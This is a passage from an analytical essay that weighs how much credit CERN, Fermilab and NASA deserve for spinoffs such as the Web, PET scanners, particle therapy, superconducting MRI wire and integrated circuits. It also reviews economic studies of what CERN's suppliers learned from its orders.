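James Gillies, who worked at CERN, argues that without the public release there would have been "web-like things" belonging to Microsoft, Apple or Vodafone, and no single open standard. OSNews' *Twenty years ago the web was donated to mankind* quotes him and agrees. Gillies has an interest in CERN's reputation, but Gopher's history gives his argument some support. Even though Gopher's owner was a public university, it tried to charge for the software, and it did not release it under a free licence until September 2000, more than seven years after the web's public release.

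On the other hand, the Minnesota team had published Gopher's protocol, so programmers could have written free versions. Competition might also have forced commercial services to link up, as it did with email. An open system would probably have come eventually, but it could have arrived much later than the technology.

### A worked example of counterfactual credit

The credit formula, C = V × T × s, multiplies a product's yearly value (V) by the years the programme saved (T) and the programme's share of the contribution (s). This example sets V at $100 billion a year for the Web. That figure and the other inputs are invented round numbers, and the example leaves out discounting.

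The one-year lead time would be right if Gopher or Hyper-G had been likely to grow quickly into something as good as the Web. The three-year lead time would be right if someone else had needed to join hypertext to the internet and then write a browser like Mosaic. The ten-year lead time comes from Berners-Lee's guess in 1989 that there might be many commercial solutions to CERN's problem in ten years.

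The two shares of credit considered for CERN are one-half and one-fifth. One-half would mean that CERN's work mattered as much as everything else that went into the Web combined, and one-fifth gives more weight to the internet, earlier hypertext and Mosaic.

| Years by which CERN brought the Web forward | Credit if CERN's share is one-fifth | Credit if CERN's share is one-half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20 billion | $50 billion |
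| 3 | $60 billion | $150 billion |
| 10 | $200 billion | $500 billion |

Changing the share multiplies the credit by two and a half, while changing the lead time multiplies it by ten. The result therefore depends more on whether a rival was one year away or ten than on whether CERN or NCSA deserves more of the praise.

V is also uncertain, and an error in it changes every figure proportionally. V is smaller if users would have had a much-improved Gopher while they waited for the Web.

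The table assumes that the rival would have been as open as the Web. Suppose instead that a closed rival had arrived after one year and been worth four-fifths as much to its users as the Web, and that an open one had taken ten years. The world would have lost $100 billion in the first year and $20 billion in each of the next nine, or $280 billion in all. Half of that is $140 billion, nearly three times the $50 billion in the table for an equally good rival one year behind. If CERN deserves a lot of credit, more of it could be for releasing the Web freely than for inventing it. CERN should also get a larger share of the credit for the release, because nobody else could have given up CERN's rights.

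### Does the Web justify the next collider?

At an assumed $100 billion a year, even the smallest figure in the table is worth more than ten years of the Member States' contributions at their 2026 level. Europeans could reasonably conclude that the Web repaid much of what they had spent on CERN. That does not mean they should pay for the collider that CERN hopes to decide on by 2028, because they would get that machine's by-products, not another Web.

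CERN has produced one invention on the scale of the Web in the seventy-odd years since governments signed its Convention. If CERN deserves $150 billion of credit for the Web, that averages about $2 billion a year, more than the Member States now pay. But a single event is very weak evidence of how often to expect another. If such inventions arrive at random, at a constant average rate, one in seventy years is statistically compatible with a true rate of anything from one every 13 years to one every 2,800 years.

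Even this range gives CERN too much credit, because people use CERN as an example of spinoffs only because the Web succeeded. Suppose that governments had funded twenty comparable laboratories over the same seventy years and that one of them had produced a Web. That would be one success in 1,400 laboratory-years, although the successful laboratory's defenders would count only its own seventy. The average credit would then be about $107 million per laboratory per year, less than a tenth of what the Member States pay CERN. Several other physics laboratories, including Fermilab near Chicago and DESY in Hamburg, also had visiting scientists and a mix of different computers, and the chronology lists them as early users of the Web. They may have had less reason to invent something similar once CERN offered the Web free, so their example is weak evidence that such laboratories rarely produce a Web.

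The Web also did not depend on any physics result, so it is not evidence that a more powerful machine will yield more valuable by-products. At most, it supports the case for large international projects in general, including those in astronomy, climate science or genetics.

The best reply is that such laboratories create unusual problems and employ people who can solve them. Berners-Lee made this argument in 1989, when he called CERN "a model in miniature" of the rest of the world in a few years' time. Thousands of people from different institutions had to share information, and nobody could make them all use the same computers. Any solution had to work on every machine without central control, and the whole internet later needed the same thing. Gopher's designers set out to serve one campus. Lee thinks CERN's need to share information across borders gave the Web an advantage.

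The reply does not depend on a physics result, and building colliders did play a part in the Web's creation. Berners-Lee opened his proposal with the question of how anyone would keep track of a project as large as the LHC. In 1985, the managers of the previous collider had chosen the internet's protocols for its control system, which helped establish those protocols at CERN.

Wenninger's second example is the Grid, which shares computing power and storage among many centres. The LHC needed it to handle its data. He quotes Bob Jones, who headed a CERN unit called openlab, as saying that the Grid "now extends into the Cloud", the rented computing that businesses use. But Wenninger does not show that cloud companies got the idea from physicists, or that they would have developed it more slowly without them.

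Unusual problems probably do lead to inventions, but that is hard to turn into a budget. Nobody can say in advance what the next invention will be worth, and the same year's work at Minnesota shows that a campus help desk could produce something close to the Web. Besides the problem itself, Berners-Lee needed a tolerant manager, some spare time and permission to give the result away, all of which any laboratory could offer cheaply. A government could also have paid for a global hypertext system directly, though in 1989 hardly anyone would have known to ask for one. At that time, few organisations had as many people as CERN trying to share information across so many kinds of computer. Large internet companies now deal with far more users and data than any physics laboratory, so they are likely to meet many of the next such problems first.

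## How accelerator and detector technology reached medicine and industry

Hospitals and factories now use thousands of machines descended from the accelerators and detectors physicists use in their research, so the link between research and by-product is much more direct than it was for the Web. Few people doubt that such transfers happened, but it is harder to say how much a particular laboratory contributed and how close others already were to developing the same technology.

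### Positron emission tomography

A positron emission tomography (PET) scanner shows where in the body a chemical collects. Doctors inject a radioactive tracer, usually a form of glucose, which tumours take up quickly. The tracer emits positrons, the antimatter counterparts of electrons. When a positron meets an electron, both vanish and produce two gamma rays that travel in opposite directions. If two detectors on opposite sides of the patient each pick up a gamma ray at the same instant, the tracer must have been somewhere on the line between them. A computer turns millions of such lines into an image.

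In 2017 CERN celebrated "Forty years since the first PET image at CERN". The image showed a mouse, and the physicists Alan Jeavons and David Townsend made it in 1977 with the radiobiologist Marilena Bianchi. The title is accurate only because it includes "at CERN". CERN's *The beginning of Positron Emission Tomography* credits William Sweet and Gordon Brownell of Massachusetts General Hospital, who in 1953 described a device for finding brain tumours with positrons. Physicists at Brookhaven National Laboratory built a ring of detectors in 1962, and a group at Washington University in St Louis presented its first scanner in 1975. According to *The contribution of medical physics to nuclear medicine*, the first commercial scanner appeared in 1976, a year before the mouse image.

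Townsend told Bressan (2005), in an interview in *PET and CT*, that "PET was not invented at CERN". Jeavons had built his detectors, gas-filled chambers that locate a particle very precisely, for another purpose. He and Townsend got the idea of using them for PET from a Californian group that was already using wire chambers for it.

CERN's larger contribution was mathematical. Early scanners used only pairs of gamma rays that stayed within one thin slice of the body, which wasted most of the radiation. Townsend and his colleagues worked out how to use pairs that crossed between slices. In 1987 and 1988, he and researchers from Brussels and Vancouver applied these and other methods to data from a new scanner at Hammersmith Hospital in London. At CERN in 1989 and 1990, his team built a cheaper scanner with a partial ring of detectors that rotated around the patient. The gaps in the ring left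 room for an X-ray scanner. *Role of PET/CT in Oropharyngeal Cancers* traces the combined PET/CT scanner to this design. Townsend and others proposed the combination in Geneva in 1991, a prototype followed in Pittsburgh in 1998, and companies announced commercial models from 2001. Townsend had left CERN's staff long before, but a laboratory prototype led fairly directly to a machine that cancer hospitals now use widely.

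The detectors in those scanners mostly came from elsewhere. Gas-filled detectors let too many gamma rays through, so hospitals preferred dense crystals that give off a flash of light when a gamma ray hits them. Chris Thompson's team in Montreal built the first scanner with bismuth germanate crystals in 1978. Charles Melcher later discovered a faster and brighter crystal, lutetium oxyorthosilicate, while working for the oil services company Schlumberger. Particle physicists bought bismuth germanate in bulk for a CERN experiment in the 1980s, when PET scanners already used it. More recently CMS, one of the large LHC experiments, chose a crystal closely related to Melcher's for a new timing detector, so CERN now benefits from a material that the PET industry learned to mass-produce.

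PET owes more to the nuclear physics of the 1930s. As *Preclinical PET and SPECT Imaging in Small Animals* explains, the short-lived isotopes in PET tracers come from cyclotrons, circular accelerators that Ernest Lawrence invented at Berkeley for nuclear research.

Hospitals would almost certainly have PET without CERN, though they might have waited a few years longer for three-dimensional images or the combined scanner. An earlier breakthrough in detectors would not have helped patients much, because American regulators did not approve the glucose tracer until 1997, 24 years after the date the same medical history gives for the first modern scanner.

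### Particle beams against cancer

X-rays damage healthy tissue in front of a tumour and behind it. Protons lose energy slowly at first and release most of it just before they stop, and their starting speed determines how deep they go. A doctor can therefore choose a speed that concentrates the damage inside the tumour, with almost none beyond it.

Robert Wilson, an American physicist who was designing a cyclotron for Harvard, proposed treating patients with protons in 1946. He pointed out that the accelerators physicists were about to build would produce protons fast enough to reach any part of the body. Doctors at Berkeley treated the first patients in 1954. They aimed at the pituitary gland in women with advanced breast cancer, hoping to cut off the hormones that fed the tumours.

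The physics laboratories have a very strong claim here. No hospital in 1954 would have paid for a machine that large based on a theoretical paper. For more than three decades, most patients were treated at physics laboratories, when physicists could spare the time. Fermilab, which Wilson later founded, then built an accelerator for Loma Linda University Medical Center in California. In 1990 Loma Linda became the first hospital to treat deep tumours with protons from its own machine.

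CERN contributed later. From 1996 to 2000 it hosted the Proton-Ion Medical Machine Study, working with Austrian and Czech partners and TERA, an Italian foundation, to design an accelerator that could treat patients with protons or with heavier carbon ions, which do more damage to tumours that resist ordinary radiation. Two treatment centres used the results. CNAO in Pavia began treating patients in 2011, and MedAustron in Wiener Neustadt followed in 2016. *Assessment of the socio-economic benefits of CERN activities* (Rosemberg, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a study by two consultancies, reports that the centres have together treated nearly 9,000 patients. The consultants stress how much depended on individual scientists, who often kept the work going without formal funding.

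Close to 410,000 people worldwide had received particle therapy by the end of 2023, according to PTCOG, the field's international association. About 350,000 of them received protons and 56,000 carbon ions. The two centres that grew out of the CERN study account for about 2% of the worldwide total. In the United States, 18,202 patients received proton therapy in 2024, according to AuntMinnie's *NAPT survey results show promise for proton therapy adoption*.

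Particle therapy itself did not depend on CERN. If CERN had not done the study, Italy and Austria could have turned to other designs. Japan had been treating patients with carbon ions at a purpose-built centre in Chiba since 1994. GSI, a German nuclear physics laboratory, developed the methods behind the Heidelberg centre, which opened in 2009, two years before Pavia. Without CERN's study, Italy and Austria might have started later or paid more, and some patients would have gone without treatment.

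Its value also depends on how much better it is than X-ray treatment, which has improved a great deal since 1946. In a large American trial reported in 2024, men with prostate cancer had about the same side effects and tumour control with protons as with modern X-ray treatment. Protons have clearer advantages for children, whose growing tissue is especially sensitive to stray radiation. Most of the 410,000 patients would otherwise have had X-rays, so multiplying their number by the full value of a cancer treatment would greatly overstate the benefit.

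### The hospital accelerator that came from radar

Most radiotherapy uses X-rays from small electron accelerators. These accelerators treat millions of people a year, according to Beam Line (1993), the magazine of the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center. Particle beams have treated far fewer people in total since 1954. Military research contributed a lot to the development of the electron accelerators.

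A linear accelerator pushes electrons along a tube with powerful microwaves. Russell and Sigurd Varian invented the klystron, which produces microwaves, at Stanford in 1937 to help detect aircraft. British physicists invented a much more powerful magnetron in 1940, and wartime radar programmes made such devices reliable. After the war, physicists used radar technology to accelerate electrons. A British team that had worked on radar helped develop the accelerator that treated its first patient at Hammersmith Hospital in 1953. At Stanford, the physicist Edward Ginzton and the radiologist Henry Kaplan treated a child with an eye tumour in 1956, using technology from the university's physics accelerators.

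Physics laboratories took microwave tubes from military radar, used them to build accelerators and passed the technology to hospitals. Groups in Britain and California began treating patients within about three years of each other, so neither can have brought the treatment forward by much. Together, their postwar work gave medicine a tool that hospitals would have struggled to develop alone, though radar research deserves a large share of the credit.

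### Magnetic resonance imaging and the Tevatron's wire

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) came from research on nuclear magnetic resonance, not from accelerators. Nuclear magnetic resonance is the tendency of some atomic nuclei in a magnetic field to absorb and emit radio waves at a frequency that depends on the field's strength. Isidor Rabi measured the effect in beams of molecules in 1938, and Edward Purcell at Harvard and Felix Bloch at Stanford detected it in ordinary matter just after the Second World War. Chemists then used it for decades to identify molecules. In 1973 the chemist Paul Lauterbur showed that if the field varies from place to place, the frequency of each signal depends on where it came from, which makes an image possible. Peter Mansfield, a physicist at Nottingham, developed faster ways to make these images.

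MRI came from work in physics and chemistry outside particle physics, although supporters of the Superconducting Super Collider invoked it in Congress. Particle physicists make a narrower claim, that Fermilab's orders for its collider, the Tevatron, created the industry that makes superconducting wire for MRI scanners. A scanner needs a strong and very steady magnetic field, and the practical way to produce one is with a coil of this wire, which carries current without resistance when it is extremely cold.

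Fermilab did not discover niobium-titanium. Berlincourt (2011), in *Niobium-Titanium*, recounts how researchers at two industrial laboratories, Bell Telephone Laboratories and Atomics International, tested alloys of niobium and titanium in 1961. The first results were discouraging, but by April 1962 Berlincourt and a colleague at Atomics International had found that severely stretching and squeezing the cold metal made it carry thirty times more current. The alloy is also easy to draw into wire, unlike many superconductors that otherwise perform better.

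The superconductor industry lacked a large buyer in the early 1970s. General Electric (GE) had spun off its superconductor business in 1971 as a small company, Intermagnetics General, partly because it expected no big market soon. Carl Rosner, who led the new company, recalls in *Intermagnetics Remembered* (2012) that Alcoa, RCA and many other large firms had also left the field.

In 1974 Fermilab's staff went to Teledyne Wah Chang, the main American supplier of niobium-titanium, and reportedly asked for the price by the ton. Their first order, about 15,000 pounds, cost roughly $750,000 at the prices of the time. Two staff members once calculated that Fermilab had bought 95% of all the niobium-titanium ever made.

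Fermilab also taught its suppliers how to make wire. It sent them kits consisting of a copper can packed with 2,100 alloy rods, each in its own copper tube. The manufacturer heated the can and drew it down to a strand less than a millimetre thick that still contained all 2,100 filaments. Early results were erratic. Fermilab tested the wire, rejected poor batches and gave larger orders to firms that improved. An expert from the University of Wisconsin visited the firms about every two weeks. By 1982 Intermagnetics, the only wire supplier left, was processing 150 cans at a time into highly uniform wire. Another company formed the strands into a flat cable that British physicists at the Rutherford Laboratory had developed, as STFC's *DNA of superconducting magnets* describes.

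Rosner told Beam Line that Fermilab had helped his company "enormously" by forcing it to learn quickly, but had removed most of its profit by buying the alloy itself. Fermilab also published what it learned, and wire makers felt this gave their secrets to foreign competitors. Rosner thought American manufacturers entered the MRI market of the 1980s weaker than they should have been. A Fermilab manager replied that a markup on the alloy would have made the Tevatron too expensive to build.

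Rosner's account is valuable because he agreed that the orders had sped up his company's learning even though he had a grievance. His complaint also suggests that much of the benefit went abroad. Intermagnetics eventually did well, and Philips bought it in 2006 for $1.3 billion.

The engineering association IEEE awarded Fermilab a plaque that credits the Tevatron with creating the manufacturing base that made MRI "viable". At the ceremony, Kathleen Amm of GE said that without the Tevatron MRI would have developed "much more slowly, or maybe not even been successful". *Deconstruction*, an article in *Symmetry*, which two American physics laboratories publish, says that before Fermilab's orders nobody made superconducting coil even on the smaller scale that MRI needed.

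The dates make the strongest version of the claim doubtful. Oxford Instruments, a British company, built the first superconducting magnet for whole-body MRI in 1980, according to Siemens Healthcare's *OMT developments and sales growth* (2018). That was three years before the Tevatron first ran but six years after Fermilab began buying alloy, so the magnet could have benefited from cheaper and better material. A physicist who worked in Mansfield's group recalls in *The Three Worlds of MRI* that the company was the world's main supplier of MRI hardware in the mid-1980s. Oxford Instruments had its own sources of expertise. UKRI's *Magnet technology in MRI scanners leads to better care at lower cost* credits research at Harwell, near Oxford, and ultimately CERN, and does not mention Fermilab when describing the technology's origins.

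Purchase records and accounts from the people who made the wire document Fermilab's role in the industry well. Its effect on MRI is much less certain, because nobody seems to have estimated how much later or more expensive scanners would have been without it. MRI would more plausibly have arrived a few years late than not at all, because manufacturers would have had good reason to pay for better wire once doctors wanted scanners. By 2013, according to the CERN Courier, MRI accounted for about €3.5 billion a year of the market for superconducting products, and large laboratories for just under €1 billion. Tens of millions of people have scans every year, so even a one-year delay would have mattered a great deal.

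### Detector chips, X-ray sources, implanted ions and touch screens

Medipix is the best documented recent example from CERN. These chips, originally for tracking particles at the LHC, sit behind a sensor and count particles of radiation one at a time. Each pixel registers only signals above a set threshold, so electrical noise does not build up in the image. Counting photons individually also lets a scanner sort them by energy, which helps distinguish materials such as bone and iodine.

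About 40 institutes have worked on the chips over three decades. The chips measure radiation on the International Space Station and help museums examine paintings. Rosemberg and colleagues report around 30 active commercial licences, more than 5 million Swiss francs in royalties over the past decade, and company sales estimated at 100 million francs or more. Two-fifths of the licences date from the past three years.

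The Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland also developed its own photon-counting chips, and its spin-off Dectris has sold detectors based on them since 2006. That work grew out of a detector for the LHC too, so if CERN's chip had never existed, much of the replacement would still have come from particle physics. The field as a whole therefore deserves more credit for photon counting than CERN does for Medipix.

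Synchrotron light sources also clearly grew out of physics accelerators. Electrons give off radiation when they follow a curved path, and the builders of early electron accelerators saw this mainly as wasted energy. General Electric staff first saw the light from one of their machines in 1947. In the 1960s and 1970s, other scientists began using the X-rays and ultraviolet light that escaped from physics accelerators. These were so bright that governments later paid for rings built only to produce them, and there are now more than fifty such sources. Biologists used them to work out the structure of the ribosome, which makes the cell's proteins, and that work won a Nobel Prize in 2009. Drug companies also use them routinely. Nobody outside physics had a reason to build the first electron rings, so without physics research these sources would probably have come much later.

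In ion implantation, chip makers fire atoms such as boron into silicon to change how it conducts electricity. The atoms' speed determines how deep they go, and their number determines how strong the effect is, which gives much better control than letting atoms soak in from a hot gas. William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, applied for a patent on the idea in 1954 while at Bell Laboratories. Companies that made accelerators for nuclear physics supplied early machines and many of the engineers. The semiconductor industry had the money and incentive to develop the process itself, but in the 1950s and 1960s it could adapt existing equipment. That equipment, too, came from work on small nuclear physics machines, which did not depend on building the next large collider.

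The weakest claim concerns the touch screen. In the early 1970s CERN was building a new accelerator whose control room would have needed thousands of buttons and knobs. Frank Beck and Bent Stumpe replaced many of them with a few screens whose labels could change. Stumpe etched tiny capacitors onto glass, and a finger near one changed its electrical charge. CERN published the design in 1973 and used the screens when the accelerator started up in 1976.

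Eric Johnson of the Royal Radar Establishment in Malvern, England, had already described a touch screen for air traffic control in a 1965 journal article. By 1972 a computer teaching system at the University of Illinois also had touch screens, which used infrared beams. CERN's engineers may not have known about Johnson's work, but the invention of the touch screen clearly did not depend on them. Phones with multi-touch screens appeared three decades later, after a great deal of work by others.

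### Counting machines, licences and start-ups

The usual estimate is that about 30,000 accelerators operate worldwide, but it dates from around 2010 and the number is probably higher now. By that estimate, about 44% are used to treat cancer patients, 41% to implant ions and roughly 1% for high-energy research. These shares show how widely the technology has spread, but they are weak evidence of what recent physics has contributed, since most of the machines are related to designs from the 1930s to the 1950s.

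CERN keeps a better record of its own transfers. It has signed more than 700 knowledge transfer contracts since 2011, including 316 licences. In 2025 it signed 89, including 28 licences, according to its annual highlights. The contracts bring in little money, partly because CERN values wide use more than revenue. Income from intellectual property averaged 1.5 million francs a year from 2007 to 2024, or about 0.1% of the Member States' current annual contributions.

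Rosemberg and colleagues estimate companies' sales by assuming that CERN received 2% of them, the rate it charges start-ups in one of its programmes. This gives at least 72.5 million francs a year. Their Medipix figures, royalties of 5 million on sales of about 100 million, suggest a rate of about 5%, which would lower the estimate to about 29 million. Both estimates leave out free releases such as the Web and count sales rather than gains.

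CERN also tracks about 100 start-ups linked to it. According to a 2026 CERN booklet, 27 of them have raised 3.2 billion francs. The full study gives the total as $3.8 billion, but according to a footnote, $2.5 billion of that is money the drug company Novartis borrowed in 2024. Novartis counts because in 2017 it bought Advanced Accelerator Applications, a CERN spin-off that makes radioactive medicines. Without that loan, the total is $1.3 billion over 18 years. The link to CERN can be loose, since a company qualifies if former staff founded it. Of 21 start-ups in a survey, over 70% had used CERN technology or know-how at their founding, but only about two attributed three-quarters or more of their value to it.

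### Strong cases and weak ones

The spinoff argument is strongest for technologies that almost no one but physicists was willing to pay for. In 1954 only physicists had a beam that could reach the pituitary gland, and in 1974 only they wanted niobium-titanium by the ton. When other groups wanted the same technology, as with touch screens and PET scanners, they usually developed it within a few years of the physicists, and often before them.

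The well-supported claims also tend to be narrow. In the article containing the Tevatron story, Judy Jackson wrote that "High-energy physics did not invent MRI" and claimed only that it had prepared the wire industry for MRI's arrival. Such qualifications are easily lost. But the narrow claim is more useful to a defender of research, because a laboratory could again place a large, demanding order for a material that has no other market yet.

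It is less clear whether physics laboratories will often be in that position again. The largest order so far for niobium-tin, a superconductor that works in stronger fields than niobium-titanium, was more than 400 tonnes for ITER, the fusion reactor under construction in France. The electron–positron collider that CERN now proposes would use superconducting cavities to accelerate particles but ordinary magnets to bend them, so it would not repeat the Tevatron's effect on the wire industry.

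## What firms learn from supplying CERN and NASA

Fermilab's orders forced Intermagnetics to learn how to make good superconducting wire years before hospitals wanted much of it. Since the 1970s, economists have been asking how often a laboratory's suppliers learn something they can sell elsewhere, and what that knowledge is worth. Most of the evidence comes from CERN, which buys from thousands of firms and has let researchers use its purchasing records.

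### How a difficult order can teach a firm

The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that people learn by trying to solve problems, and that they soon learn little more if the problem stays the same. A firm learns little from making its thousandth standard pump. If a laboratory asks it for a pump that can reach a far better vacuum, its engineers may have to try new materials, weld differently and test every part. After the contract ends, the firm can use what they learned in products for other customers.

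Castelnovo, Florio and colleagues, in *The economic impact of technological procurement for large-scale research infrastructures* (2018), give two reasons why a laboratory's suppliers might learn more than other firms. Physicists looking for something nobody has seen often need equipment that does not exist yet. And because CERN does not seek a profit, it usually does not ask for a share of what the firm later earns from its new skills. CERN also reduces the firm's risk, since its staff often test prototypes and take responsibility for unproven designs.

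Many orders involve none of this. CERN also buys standard products, and a firm that sells it ordinary cable is unlikely to learn much.

### Asking the firms what they gained

Schmied (1975), in *A study of economic utility resulting from CERN contracts*, made the first attempt to put a number on the benefit. Economic utility means the extra sales and cost savings that firms attribute to their CERN contracts. Dividing it by the value of the contracts gives a ratio:

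utility ratio = (extra sales + cost savings) / value of contracts

The estimates came from interviews. *Results of attempts to quantify the secondary economic effects* (Schmied, 1982) reports that more than 300 industrial managers helped develop the method for the research on CERN and similar work on the European Space Agency (ESA).

A second CERN study ran from 1977 to 1984, and most of its team were CERN's own staff, according to CERN Archives' *Second CERN Utility Study (SCUS)*. The team interviewed 160 of the 519 firms that supplied high-technology components. Castelnovo and colleagues report that the study found each franc CERN spent with these firms led to about three francs of extra sales and savings.

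Later accounts give slightly different numbers. In *Technology Transfer and Technological Learning through CERN's procurement activity* (2004), Bianchi-Streit, who worked on the second study, gives 3 to 3.5 for the CERN and ESA studies together. CERN Courier's *Can companies benefit from Big Science?* (2003) gives 3.7 for CERN and 2.7 for ESA.

These ratios apply only to high-technology purchases, and CERN spends most of its money on other things, including salaries. Bianchi-Streit also reports that purchases from 1973 to 1982 would generate utility by 1987 equal to 60% of what CERN cost. If that figure and the ratio of about three cover the same purchases, high-technology orders made up only about a fifth of the cost. The study finished in 1984, so some of the utility was a forecast.

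Like the totals in the Chapman study of NASA spinoffs, these ratios count sales rather than gains. Suppose a firm has a CERN contract worth 1 million francs and attributes 2.7 million of extra sales and 0.3 million of savings to it, which gives a utility ratio of three. If the firm keeps 5% of the extra sales as profit, close to the average for the CERN suppliers that Castelnovo and colleagues studied, it gains about 0.44 million francs, including the savings. Its workers and customers may also gain, but most of the remaining money pays for materials and labour that could have produced something else. The difference matters when supplier surveys are used in a larger calculation, as in *Forecasting the Socio-Economic Impact of the Large Hadron Collider* (Florio, Forte and Sirtori, 2016).

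Later surveys mostly asked firms what had changed rather than how much they had earned. *Technology transfer and technological learning through CERN's procurement activity* (Autio, Bianchi-Streit and Hameri, 2003) surveyed 629 technology-intensive firms among the 6,806 that supplied CERN from 1997 to 2001, and 154 answered. *Big science, learning, and innovation* (Florio, Giffoni and colleagues, 2018) covered suppliers of all kinds. Of the 4,200 firms that had received an order worth more than 10,000 Swiss francs between 1995 and 2015, about 2,500 had a working email address, and 669 answered.

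| What firms attributed to CERN | Autio and colleagues (154 firms) | Florio and colleagues (669 firms) |
|---|---|---|
| Better technical knowledge | 44% | 55% |
| New products | 38% | 42% |
| Entry into a new market | 17% | 16% |
| A new research and development team | 13% | 6% |
| A new business unit | 14% | 6% |

The two surveys had fairly similar results, considering that they covered different kinds of firms and used slightly different questions. About half the firms said they had learned something, but far fewer had reorganised their business around what they learned.

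Learning did not often bring firms higher sales or profits. Only 18% of the firms that answered Florio and colleagues said that working with CERN had increased their sales to other customers. About 12% reported higher profits, 3% lower production costs and 7% some financial loss. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), the average answer on whether outside sales had risen was 2.63, closer to disagreement than agreement.

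A ratio of three could still be right for the firms in the 1984 study. They all made high-technology components, and a few very successful firms could account for most of the new business. But it would be a mistake to tell a government that its firms can expect three francs of new business for every franc of CERN orders.

Florio and colleagues also found that firms did better when they worked closely with CERN's staff, which fits the idea that firms learn from the work itself. However, CERN's engineers may also choose to spend more time with firms that are already good. One in five of the firms had frequent and intense contact with CERN, while 28% worked from the specifications with little contact.

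All these surveys, like Chapman's, rely on managers' judgement, and a manager may remember the CERN contract better than the other reasons a product succeeded. Firms that enjoyed the work may also be more likely to reply, and the surveys can't include replies from firms that went bankrupt.

### Comparing firms before and after their first order

Castelnovo and colleagues used company accounts to avoid these problems. Of the 1,296 suppliers that had received an order worth more than 10,000 francs for the Large Hadron Collider, they found accounts covering enough years for 365. They compared each firm's yearly results before and after its first order, using data from 1991 to 2014. Because the firms started supplying CERN in different years, they could separate the effect of the order from that of a boom or recession.

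After their first order, firms invested more in intangible assets, which include research. They filed roughly 1.5 to 2.2 times as many patents a year, depending on which other factors the researchers allowed for. Sales per employee, revenue and profit grew faster.

The direction of these results is more convincing than their size. After a firm's first order from CERN, its yearly change in revenue was about €31 million higher on average, but the median revenue in the data was only about €11 million a year. The average order in the survey by Florio and colleagues was worth €63,000. CERN can hardly have caused an increase that large, and a few very large companies probably dominate the average. Profit margin, which depends less on firm size, rose by about 0.85 percentage points a year more than before. The average margin was 4.7%, so margins would nearly triple in ten years at that rate.

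The method also cannot fully separate the effect of winning a contract from the qualities that help firms win one. It removes differences between firms that stay the same over time, such as better management. But if a firm hires excellent engineers in 1999, wins a CERN order in 2000 and grows quickly afterwards, the estimated effect of the order may include the effect of the engineers. Every firm in the sample eventually became a supplier, so there was no comparison group of firms that never did.

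CERN's purchasing rules reduce this problem a little. CERN often has to accept the lowest bid that meets its specifications, and it sometimes favours firms from countries that have won less than their share of contracts. Firms therefore win orders partly for reasons unrelated to their prospects.

The sample also excluded Swiss firms, which made up 30% of the original suppliers, because they do not have to publish their accounts. More than half of the 365 firms included were French. The researchers did not study which firms went out of business.

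Bastianin, Castelnovo and Zirulia (2025), in *Overcoming the innovation threshold through innovative public procurement*, tried to provide the missing comparison group. Of the 741 suppliers they studied, none of which had filed a patent before 1995, 158 filed their first after they began working for CERN. The increase in first patents appeared three to seven years after the first order, mainly among smaller firms and those with technically demanding orders. It also appeared among firms whose orders were below the median value, which suggests that CERN's money was not the only cause.

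The researchers then matched 640 suppliers with 2,968 firms in the United States and Japan, which are not CERN Member States. They matched the firms by industry, size, age and the amount of patenting in their regions. By this comparison, a CERN contract raised the yearly chance of a first patent by 55% to 86%. When the researchers compared suppliers only with one another, the increase was 6% to 9% in each year when there was one.

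The true effect could be anywhere in between, or smaller. The matched firms were not very similar to the suppliers. In the same calculation, suppliers were at least 2.4 times as likely as the matched firms to start patenting, even setting aside any change that came with the contract. The researchers had no financial accounts for the American and Japanese firms, so they could not match them on profits or research spending. They wrote the paper while contributing to the study for CERN's proposed next collider, which is a reason to want someone else to repeat the results, though it does not make them wrong.

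It is also unclear who owns the inventions that suppliers develop for CERN. Castelnovo and colleagues wrote in 2018 that CERN lets suppliers patent them, but Bastianin and colleagues, including Castelnovo, wrote in 2025 that CERN alone owns any intellectual property created under a contract. If the later paper is right, a supplier can profit from its new skills and from later inventions, but not from owning what it invented for CERN.

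### Reputation, rivals and other customers

Even if a CERN contract makes a firm more successful, other firms may lose as a result. In the survey by Florio and colleagues, 62% of firms had used CERN as an important marketing reference, slightly more than the share that said they had improved their know-how. If a hospital buys a magnet from a CERN supplier instead of an equally good competitor because CERN's name impressed it, the supplier's sales rise and the competitor's fall. The hospital is no better off, but the utility ratio would count the whole sale.

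Castelnovo and colleagues tested whether reputation could explain their results. If only CERN's name mattered, firms selling it standard products should have gained as much as firms selling it high technology. After the first order, the yearly change in operating profit was €8.6 million higher for the high-technology suppliers, while the others showed no clear change. This is good evidence that reputation isn't the only factor. But revenue rose in both groups, and the estimated rise in profit margin was larger among the suppliers of standard products, though too uncertain to rely on. A reputation for meeting CERN's hardest specifications may also be worth more than a reputation for selling it standard products.

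Firms can also learn from other customers with difficult requirements. Castelnovo and colleagues cite research on Swedish military jets, whose development turned the aircraft industry into a kind of "technical university" for its suppliers. Nearly half of the firms that answered Florio and colleagues' survey had already worked with large laboratories before they supplied CERN. Firms paid the same money to build fusion reactors or weather satellites would have learned something too, and none of these studies compares CERN with another demanding customer.

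### Integrated circuits for Apollo and Minuteman

The Apollo programme bought large numbers of integrated circuits when almost nobody else wanted them. These early chips, which put several transistors and their connections on one piece of semiconductor, were expensive, and most computer makers did not yet trust them. Engineers at Texas Instruments and Fairchild had invented the integrated circuit by 1959, before President Kennedy proposed going to the Moon.

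In 1962 the MIT Instrumentation Laboratory, which was designing Apollo's guidance computer for NASA, chose to build it from chips. Each computer needed thousands of them, and the usual estimate is that Apollo used about 60% of American chip production in 1963. To make the computer more reliable, the designers built nearly all its logic from a single simple type of chip. Manufacturers could get a lot of practice making it, and the laboratory could test large batches, reject bad ones and tell the makers what had gone wrong.

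According to the standard industry figures, the average price of a chip in the United States fell from about $50 in 1962 to a little over $2 in 1968, while the government's share of purchases fell from nearly all to less than 40%. The sequence is clearer than for most other spinoff claims, with public buyers paying for the early, expensive chips and private buyers taking over once chips were cheap and had proved reliable.

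Also in 1962, the US Air Force chose integrated circuits for the guidance system of its Minuteman II nuclear missile, and Texas Instruments designed a set for it. Each missile used about 2,000 chips. Apollo needed fewer than a hundred guidance computers, while the Air Force wanted hundreds of missiles, and by the middle of the decade the Minuteman program had become the larger customer. It also needed a wider variety of chips, so its suppliers had to learn to design new ones as well as make one type well.

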